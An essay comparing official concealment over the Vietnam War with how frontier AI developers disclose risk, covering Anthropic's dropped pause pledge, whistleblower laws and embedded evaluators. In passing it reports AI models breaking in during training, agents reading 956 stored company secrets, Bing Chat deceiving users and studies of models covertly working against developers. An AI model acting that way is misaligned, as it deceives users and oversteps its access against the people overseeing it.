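| The government classified its papers | The company keeps its test results confidential | Documented |

### Investors, rivals and launch dates

Investors are the closest equivalent an AI developer has to voters. They could be a "critical constituency" in Rovner's sense, because a developer needs their money to train its next model. A chief executive who is about to sell shares therefore has a reason to play down the risks. But investors may see a frightening model as a valuable one, and they have legal protection that voters lack. American securities law forbids a company selling shares to mislead buyers about important facts, including through half-truths,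 whereas nobody could sue Johnson for the troop figures he left out of his July 1965 press conference.

Competition is much better documented, but mainly as a reason to keep building. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of AI development, argues that competition rewards companies for putting speed ahead of thorough safety work. Holden Karnofsky led the latest rewriting of Anthropic's safety rules. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post explaining the changes, he says he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat another company's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". A developer in this position could doubt that its course was safe but continue anyway, much as McNamara recommended more troops while doubting that they would work.

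Washington worried that Hanoi would hold out longer if it learned of American officials' doubts. Competition gives an AI company a less clear reason to hide its doubts. A company that admitted its model was dangerous might lose some customers to a rival, but the rival is probably building a similar model with similar problems and could not easily claim to be safer.

A launch date is a public commitment in Rovner's sense, because missing it embarrasses the company. Executives might then press the model's testers to find it ready. No evidence has emerged that a launch date changed an assessment this way, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of the opposite.

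### Shares, access and confidentiality

An employee who owns part of the company can lose money when bad news lowers its value. Senior officials in the 1960s had no comparable financial stake in the war, and McNamara had turned down better-paid work. The financial motive for silence may therefore be stronger at an AI developer than in the Pentagon, although it is also easier to see and guard against.

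Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and in some cases sends it to an outside reviewer. The reviewer may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue and reputation, since an organisation that needs access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The policy sets no such conditions for the two people who approve the report, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They could hardly meet them, since they work for the company.

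Confidentiality is the closest parallel with Vietnam. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers do not disclose much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose during development and their models' results on internal tests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that most of what outsiders learn about developers' practices is information the developers deliberately released, whether by choice, by industry custom or because a law required it. In a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft promises to publish each model's risk classification while taking care "to protect commercially sensitive information".

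Some of this secrecy protects the public. A company should not publish a detailed account of how its model helped a tester design a pathogen, for example. Anthropic allows itself to remove such material from its Risk Reports, along with trade secrets and "other confidential business information", a phrase broad enough to cover an embarrassing test result. Its rules require an outside review of the cuts only when a report covers an exceptionally capable model and omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) said that its models did not yet meet the conditions for a compulsory review, though it was running trials of one.

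McNaughton's frankest memoranda went to a handful of people, whereas Anthropic promises to share the uncut reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. Many employees could then notice if the public version was misleading, but they could not see judgements that the leaders never wrote down. Some of the gloomiest judgements of the Vietnam War survive only because McNaughton kept a diary.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

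Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic described levels of dangerous capability in advance, tied each level to a set of safeguards, and committed to stop if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless Anthropic's precautions kept the risk acceptable.

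On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot's summary of the interview, Amodei and the board approved the change unanimously.

Anthropic called its main reason a "collective action problem". The danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to add safeguards while the others carry on, Anthropic argued, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. The company acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. McNamara probably stayed in office for a similar reason, believing that nobody else could better resist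 further escalation.

In the announcement, Anthropic gave three more specific reasons. Its tests were ambiguous, so it often could not say whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. The American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so other companies were unlikely to have to follow. And one company alone might be unable to achieve the safeguards planned for the most capable models. On this last point, Anthropic cited a RAND study on protecting models from theft, which found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the old promise by defining the future safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

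The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, in which the company promises to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to have one. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In that case, Anthropic will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions match theirs.

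These terms give a company that wants to go ahead a reason to believe that its rivals are close behind, because its duty to delay in the first situation ends when it loses its lead. Anthropic weighs the evidence itself and admits that it will often lack enough information to tell which situation it is in. During the Vietnam War, the CIA and MACV at least produced competing estimates of the enemy's strength.

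#### How the pledge affected risk assessment

Karnofsky said that the old pledge put pressure on Anthropic's judgements about its own models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. That would have hurt the company badly and, he thought, done the public little good. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities" and to find that the company's safeguards were on track, but he did not think Anthropic had "actually made unreasonable calls".

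This is the best first-hand evidence that an incentive like those Vietnam-era officials faced operates inside an AI developer. Karnofsky's account closely fits the first of Rovner's two conditions, a public commitment that would be damaging to reverse. It does not describe an executive telling the testers what to find. Karnofsky also has a stake in the matter, since he works for Anthropic, is married to its president and was defending a change he had led. His admission that the pressure existed is therefore more credible than his assurance that nobody gave in to it.

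The pledge also sounded firmer than it was. As Williams and Freund point out, a footnote had always allowed exceptions. At first these were limited to an "extreme emergency", but the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers missed this or thought it unimportant, and Anthropic did not correct them. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the post on LessWrong, an online forum, recalled that in almost every conversation about the policy, Anthropic employees had called it an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it.

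Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. By his account, the adviser who worked on the policy full-time wanted to abandon its central promise at around the time Anthropic repeated it in version 2.2. He also believed that no leading developer would unilaterally pause or slow significantly because of such a policy. This comes closer to an internal–public gap than any of the 2026 incidents, although it concerns what the company would do, not how dangerous its models were. One adviser's opinion does not show what Amodei or the board thought, and they may have meant the promise when they approved it. The employees who vouched for the promise may also have been sincere, since they had the same public text as everyone else.

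Anthropic then announced the change, explained it and published the new text with a log of earlier versions. The Johnson administration had avoided this kind of disclosure in April 1965, when officials had orders to make the Marines' new mission look consistent with existing policy. Still, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, and asked to what extent it had broken its promises.

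Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its pledge, but became more favourable. They saw three options for Anthropic: pause and fall behind, keep the pledge and use the footnote to escape it, or drop the pledge and say why. They preferred the last, because using the footnote would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the danger even when they added a lot. But they also thought that a pause would have been a credible sign of alarm, and that a Risk Report admitting to unacceptable risk while justifying a release would not provoke the same reaction. Without the pledge, Anthropic can more easily admit that a model is dangerous, but the admission commits it to less.

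According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators. Each may be right about his own position, but a regulator who hears this from every company still has to find out how worried each company is.

### Four ways to manage bad news

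A company can keep evidence of danger from outsiders without making a false statement. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, a paper by Ezell and Bucknall for a workshop at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, uses the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to identify four kinds of practice. Recent events in AI may be examples of these practices, but the paper does not make those connections, and none of the events proves bad faith.

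The first kind, called information generation, is influencing what research is done and how. When OpenAI asked outside organisations to review the Hugging Face attack, it limited them to the events of one week in July, so their reviews produced no evidence about whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

Information visibility means controlling who sees the evidence, inside the company as well as outside. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a browsing assistant that sometimes became deceptive or aggressive with its users. Microsoft never published a report on what had happened, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Users had seen the behaviour, but the explanation stayed private.

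A company can also influence how much people trust the evidence and how they interpret it, which Ezell and Bucknall call perceived credibility. Anthropic first described its models' break-ins as mainly an operational failure, which encouraged readers to worry more about the test set-up than the model. It revised that account a month later.

The fourth category, information acknowledgment, covers avoiding or limiting recognition of a risk. Anthropic's staff would have done this if they had given in to the pressure Karnofsky described, which was to find that a model had not crossed a threshold.

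Research that was never done is the hardest of these to detect afterwards. Historians could compare McNamara's speeches with his private views because he had asked his staff awkward questions and they had written down the answers. A company that avoids asking such questions has no private answers to conceal, and even a leak of its entire archive would not show a gap. Of the seven remedies Ezell and Bucknall propose, compulsory experiments and outside risk assessments would help most with this problem. Others, such as changes to liability rules and limits on confidentiality, would do more to bring out existing evidence.

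### A hypothetical: four teams and one word

In an invented case, a developer asks four of its teams to estimate the chance that its models will cause a serious incident in the coming year. They answer 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent, a mean of 18.75 per cent. An analyst summarises the answers for the executives, who approve a sentence for the public.

| Document | What it contains | Why it is not false |
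|---|---|---|
| Four team reports | 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent | Each team gives its honest estimate |
| Summary for executives | "Excluding one outlier, the median estimate is 10 per cent" | The remaining estimates are 5, 10 and 20, and the middle one is 10 |
| Public text | "We assess the risk as low" | The company has never defined "low", and its executives consider 10 per cent low |

The analyst could defend each step. People drop outliers so that one mistaken answer does not distort the result, and they use the median because it is less sensitive to extreme values than the mean. But the median already limits the influence of the highest estimate, so there was little need to do both. The median of all four answers is 15 per cent.

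The 40 per cent estimate is also not an obvious outlier, because each estimate is double the one below it. If the analyst had dropped both the highest and the lowest, the answer would again have been 15. Removing only the highest lowers the mean from 18.75 to about 11.7, and switching to the median lowers the result to 10.

If the executives have no reason to trust one team more than another, 18.75 per cent is the best single estimate for the year, because there is a one-in-four chance that the most pessimistic team is right. They should also want to know which team that is. It might have misunderstood the question, or it might be the only one that has read the incident reports, as Sam Adams had read the captured documents. The difference between the estimates is larger over several years. If the annual chance stayed the same, 10 per cent a year would mean about a 41 per cent chance of at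 least one serious incident in five years, while 40 per cent a year would mean about 92 per cent.

Ordinary readers might take "low" to mean one chance in a thousand. Whoever wrote the public sentence deliberately left out the important number if they knew all four, but may have sincerely thought "low" was fair if they had read only the summary. An investigator who later obtained only the summary would also underestimate the gap, as would a historian who had only the final intelligence estimate of April 1963.

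The company could have prevented this by publishing the range of 5 to 40 per cent. Under Anthropic's current policy, the directors receive the internal reviewers' comments with each Risk Report, so they might see a dissenting estimate, but Anthropic does not promise to publish the comments. Nothing suggests that Anthropic reached its "low" rating for Claude Opus 5.5 by steps like these.

### Where the comparison fails

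The biggest difference from Vietnam is that leaders of AI developers often warn publicly about the dangers, as Amodei did in September. Any gap at such a company could therefore be the reverse, with executives less worried in private than in public. Karnofsky, for instance, did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high, though he said this publicly.

The gap could also differ by audience. A company may describe the same model as dangerous to legislators, reliable to customers and profitable to investors, and each description may be accurate but incomplete. AI developers may also tell their rivals about weaknesses that their customers never hear of, whereas Washington tried to keep its doubts from Hanoi. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models,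 according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. There can be good safety reasons for not telling the public about a flaw, because publishing it could help people exploit it.

A second difficulty is that there is no agreed measure of the risk. MACV and the CIA disagreed about the size of the enemy's forces, but they were estimating something that could in principle be counted. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests for biological risk, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but it does not think that passing them shows the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such trials finish. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after Anthropic adopted stronger protections as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk they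 were meant to address was high.

This makes it difficult to accuse a developer of hiding its real opinion, since it may not have a settled one. A developer that is honestly uncertain and one that finds vagueness convenient would write similar statements. The lack of a measure also protects a careless company, because only a disaster would show that it was wrong to call the risk "low".

Developers also publish material that the Pentagon would have classified. The government kept the JASON scientists' findings on the bombing secret, while an AI company often publishes the results of comparable tests on its own product in a system card. Anthropic has promised to explain in its Risk Reports why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Outsiders can also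 test a released model themselves, whereas reporters could not test a bombing campaign. They cannot test unreleased models, however, and several of the break-ins of 2026 occurred during training and testing.

A comparison with the Pentagon may be too generous to AI developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* notes that before 2020 researchers could obtain the code, models and methods behind most leading AI systems, and that companies have since become more selective about what they release. Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's new reports but observed that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

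### Whether alarm serves the companies

Some critics doubt that public warnings count as candour. In their view, a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful, which attracts investors and customers. The warnings may also encourage rules that only large companies can afford to follow, and draw attention away from harms that are already happening. On this account, a historian would be wrong to treat the warnings as confessions, because they help sell the product.

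Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a related argument about the companies' safety work, including bias controls, evaluation frameworks, techniques for aligning models, and privacy technologies such as encryption and synthetic data. Companies present this work as a response to public concerns, but Yew and Judge argue that it also serves to influence the law. Their paper supports the general suspicion that safety can be useful to a business. It is weaker evidence that public alarm is useful in the same way, since alarm might just as easily lead to strict regulation as prevent it.

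A warning can be profitable and still be sincere, so a commercial motive does not settle what the speaker believes. The marketing explanation also fits some disclosures much better than others. It fits Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model was too powerful to release widely, which was good publicity. It does not fit Anthropic's admission that its exposure had grown faster than its defences, or OpenAI's report that its own agents had read 956 of its stored secrets. These disclosures made the companies look careless and would hardly attract customers with confidential data to store. If Anthropic hoped for favourable regulation, the warnings had achieved little by February 2026, when it wrote that safety-oriented discussion had yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level.

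Critics have a stronger case when a warning would harm the company's interests. Williams and Freund thought that Anthropic's efforts to secure stronger regulation fell short of what its own argument about collective action required, although they recognised that the political climate made this difficult. Keeping its promise to pause would have been the most damaging warning for Anthropic to give, and the company withdrew the promise before having to keep it. Its defence is that a pause would have set it back a great deal without slowing anyone else. That may be correct, but it is a prediction about competitors, and outsiders can check it no better than they can check the company's estimate of the risk.

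## Ways for internal doubts to reach outsiders

An official who doubted the Vietnam War could resign, tell Congress or leak documents. Few did so in time to affect a decision. McCone resigned in 1965 and did not make his warning public. Ball left the State Department in September 1966 without publicly attacking the war. James Thomson, an Asia specialist on the White House staff, also left in 1966 but did not publish his criticisms until April 1968, in The Atlantic. He thought officials had kept quiet mainly to stay "effective", conceding one question so that their superiors would still listen to them on the next.

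A resignation shows outsiders that someone disagreed, but not what he had read or whether his colleagues believed their own statements. Testimony can show more if the witness knows the current secret estimates and is free to discuss them. At Senator Fulbright's televised hearings in February 1966, the best-known critics were the diplomat George Kennan and the retired general James Gavin, who had both left the government. McNamara disclosed some of his doubts to senators in August 1967, when it suited the policy he preferred. Leaked documents were the best evidence because they carried dates, which let readers check them against speeches. But Ellsberg's leak came more than three years after McNamara left office, and it led to espionage charges.

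### The Dissent Channel

In 1970 about fifty Foreign Service officers signed a letter protesting the invasion of Cambodia, and Nixon wanted them fired. The next year the State Department created the Dissent Channel, partly because many people believed the department had stifled disagreement over Vietnam. Employees can use the channel when they cannot get a full or timely hearing for an objection to foreign policy through the normal chain of command. The message goes to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house strategists, who pass it to the Secretary and a few other senior officials. The staff should acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals and require that messages stay inside the government.

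The known effects of these dissent messages are modest. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a dissent signed by twenty of his colleagues against Washington's silence over the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. Nixon kept his policy, and Blood lost his post. In 2016, 51 diplomats urged air strikes on the Syrian government, which President Obama did not order. About a thousand employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, and his press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave. Employees usually send a handful of messages a year. Most stay secret, so some may have changed policy without outsiders knowing.

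On 13 July 2021, 23 members of the American embassy staff in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse quickly. Five days earlier, President Biden had publicly called a complete Taliban takeover "highly unlikely". Kabul fell on 15 August. Because the two statements came from different people, they do not show that Biden was hiding a forecast. But the message gives investigators a dated record of what Secretary of State Antony Blinken had been told. Such a record can help outsiders tell a sincere error from a lie, if they get to read it.

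The channel would not have solved the main problem of the 1960s, which was that voters and most of Congress did not see the doubts that Ball and McNamara had given Johnson in writing.

### Agreements that forbade criticism

Departing OpenAI employees once had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or broke the agreement later, could lose shares they had already earned. Willison quotes this account from the journalist Kelsey Piper, who had seen the agreement.

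Under this non-disparagement agreement, a former employee could not say that OpenAI's public statements were too hopeful, even if he relied only on published information. He could not mention the agreement either, so outsiders could easily mistake his silence for confidence in the company.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, says he risked about $2 million in shares, or 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The company backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

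In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They explained that ordinary whistleblower law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not illegal.

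OpenAI has since published its internal policy on raising concerns. OpenAI (2026) says that the policy forbids retaliation and protects reports to government agencies, and that employees can use an anonymous line. Current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. In July 2025 OpenAI was the only one of six leading developers with a public whistleblowing policy. A year later Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, still urged DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud to establish and publicise one. Its reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but undermined by the company's "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement".

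A published policy is useful only if employees trust it. AIWI found 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders at AI and technology companies went anonymously to journalists. In one, insiders said that OpenAI had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. A company could report the results of such tests accurately while letting readers assume that they applied to the released product. AIWI worked from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

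Insiders have also exposed an apparently false company statement. The legislators Warren and Trahan wrote to Altman that in 2022 Microsoft had tested the unreleased GPT-4 in its search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee reported it. Microsoft's spokesman either lied or did not know about the test.

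Early in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the company accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Balesni believed it had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been METR's technical contact when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, the three researchers wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but either would make the remaining staff more careful about talking to evaluators.

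### Whom the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, protects some employees of the developers with the most computing power when they report a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who read an alarming memo would not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces the narrow eligibility to late amendments. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but not to newspapers.

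SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and covered employees can report violations. This comes close to banning the worst gaps between what a company believes internally and what it says publicly. The ban covers deliberate falsehoods and some selective statements, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption protects most sincere errors and probably most hedges, since a company that calls a risk "low" can usually find a reasonable interpretation of the word.

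Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) objects that SB 53 leaves out most AI workers and does not explicitly let whistleblowers recover their financial losses. Its writers are lawyers who represent whistleblowers, but the objection is serious because an employee with valuable shares has a lot to lose.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It protects employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants, whatever their role, if they reasonably believe their information is true. They can go straight to the authorities. They can usually go public only if a report has brought no adequate response, if the public is in imminent danger, or if they risk retaliation or a cover-up by the authorities. The information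 must concern a breach of the law, so the directive is little help to someone who thinks a lawful product is dangerous. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so concealing a bad assessment might be a breach. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, which may not protect an engineer employed in San Francisco.

In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security failures, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, health or national security. Unlike ordinary whistleblower law, it would protect warnings about some dangers that break no law. But an employee who thought a risk the company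 rated "low" should be rated "moderate" might struggle to show a specific danger. The bill would also override non-disparagement agreements and entitle a worker who won a retaliation case to reinstatement and back pay.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The bill has supporters in both parties, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the timing of any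 AI law uncertain.

Employees who think a company has misled investors can already go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected in large cases. This route suits selective statements because securities law covers half-truths, but it has become less inviting. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, reports that SEC awards fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year and that the commission has put less effort into punishing companies whose agreements discourage people from contacting it.

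### Evaluators inside the companies

A whistleblower can report only what someone inside already suspects. No employee could have warned the public about the break-ins that Anthropic missed for months. Outside evaluators who can read the records of past tests might find what the company missed.

When Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he promised outside evaluators access like an employee's and the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman pledged to match him. But in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. If the two sources were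 right, the companies were privately seeking more control than their public promises allowed. That is a reason to read the final terms closely, though it differs from hiding a forecast.

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it aimed to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table gives the terms for four of the evaluators at the two companies.

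| Evaluator | Work | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
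| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six staff for four months | Selected models and records, and approved employees | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

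The details for METR and SecureBio come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. The fourth organisation at OpenAI, Goodfire, will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish what it learns.

OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluators say their access is not "employee-like". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz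 (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought OpenAI was retreating from the promise.

Embedded evaluators should be good at finding sincere errors, and also falsehoods if the developer has made a definite claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards, which evidence could disprove. "We assess the risk as low" is much harder to refute. An evaluator could still expose the hedge by asking what probability the company had in mind and publishing the answer, or the company's refusal to give one.

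Selective statements are harder to catch, because a reviewer who checks only the redactions can miss evidence that was never included. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged whether the redactions were justified. In another earlier review, of Anthropic's February Risk Report, the section on automated research had no redactions to assess, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

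Apollo's terms with OpenAI are weakest when it comes to revealing employees' private judgements. Apollo's staff cannot publish what they learn from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. They can usually check a remark about a training run against the records. But if a manager told them he thought disaster twice as likely as the company admitted, there might be no record to check. Apollo can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which would at least alert readers. Without internal messages, evaluators at OpenAI are roughly like a historian with official reports but no diary like McNaughton's.

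Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors could learn that a public statement was misleading without the public finding out. Transluce also plans to report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

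Evaluators need time and independence as well as access. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents that it considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A valuable commercial partnership could discourage a harsh report as much as owning shares would.

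### The accord, the audits and the courts

Neither company has a legal duty to admit these evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It encourages companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but CNBC reported that questions about funding, access and reporting remained open. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting the accord. The accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's promise, because a company could meet its terms by hiring an auditor who published very little. On its own, the accord might not expose any gap between a company's private views and its public statements.

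An Illinois law will require audits, but not until 2028. Their value will depend on whether auditors assess the danger itself or only check whether the company followed its published rules. Checking compliance would catch a company that falsely claimed to have run its tests, but not a sincere error in the tests' design or a rule so vague that almost any conduct complied with it.

Courts can compel people to produce documents and testify under oath. When Westmoreland sued CBS, officers admitted that MACV's figures were too low, and something similar could happen in California. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over what its attorney general called a "loss of control", citing 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the case goes far enough, lawyers could compare OpenAI's internal messages with its public statements, which might expose false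 or selective claims. But a lawsuit covers only the matters in dispute, may take years, and can end in a settlement that keeps the documents private.

### When staff expect publication

Internal papers may become less candid as outsiders become more likely to read them. When a House committee demanded the Kabul message in 2023, Blinken argued that employees would not use the Dissent Channel frankly if they expected their words to become public. He let members read a redacted copy after the committee's chairman threatened to hold him in contempt of Congress.

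Officials who want to avoid embarrassment have reason to claim that the risk of disclosure discourages candid writing, and nobody can count the memoranda that people decide not to write. But the fear of leaks did affect how McNaughton's staff wrote about Vietnam. At an AI developer, an analyst who expects a prosecutor to read his estimate may write "elevated" instead of "40 per cent", or make a phone call and write nothing down. The company's executives would then be less well informed, and hedging that had appeared only in public statements would spread to the internal record.

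Developers can reduce this problem by controlling who reads what, and when. Evaluators could read candid papers in confidence and publish only their conclusions, as long as they could also say when the company had stopped them from publishing something important. A developer could publish the range of its teams' estimates without naming the teams, so that an analyst who wrote "40 per cent" would not have to defend the number in public.
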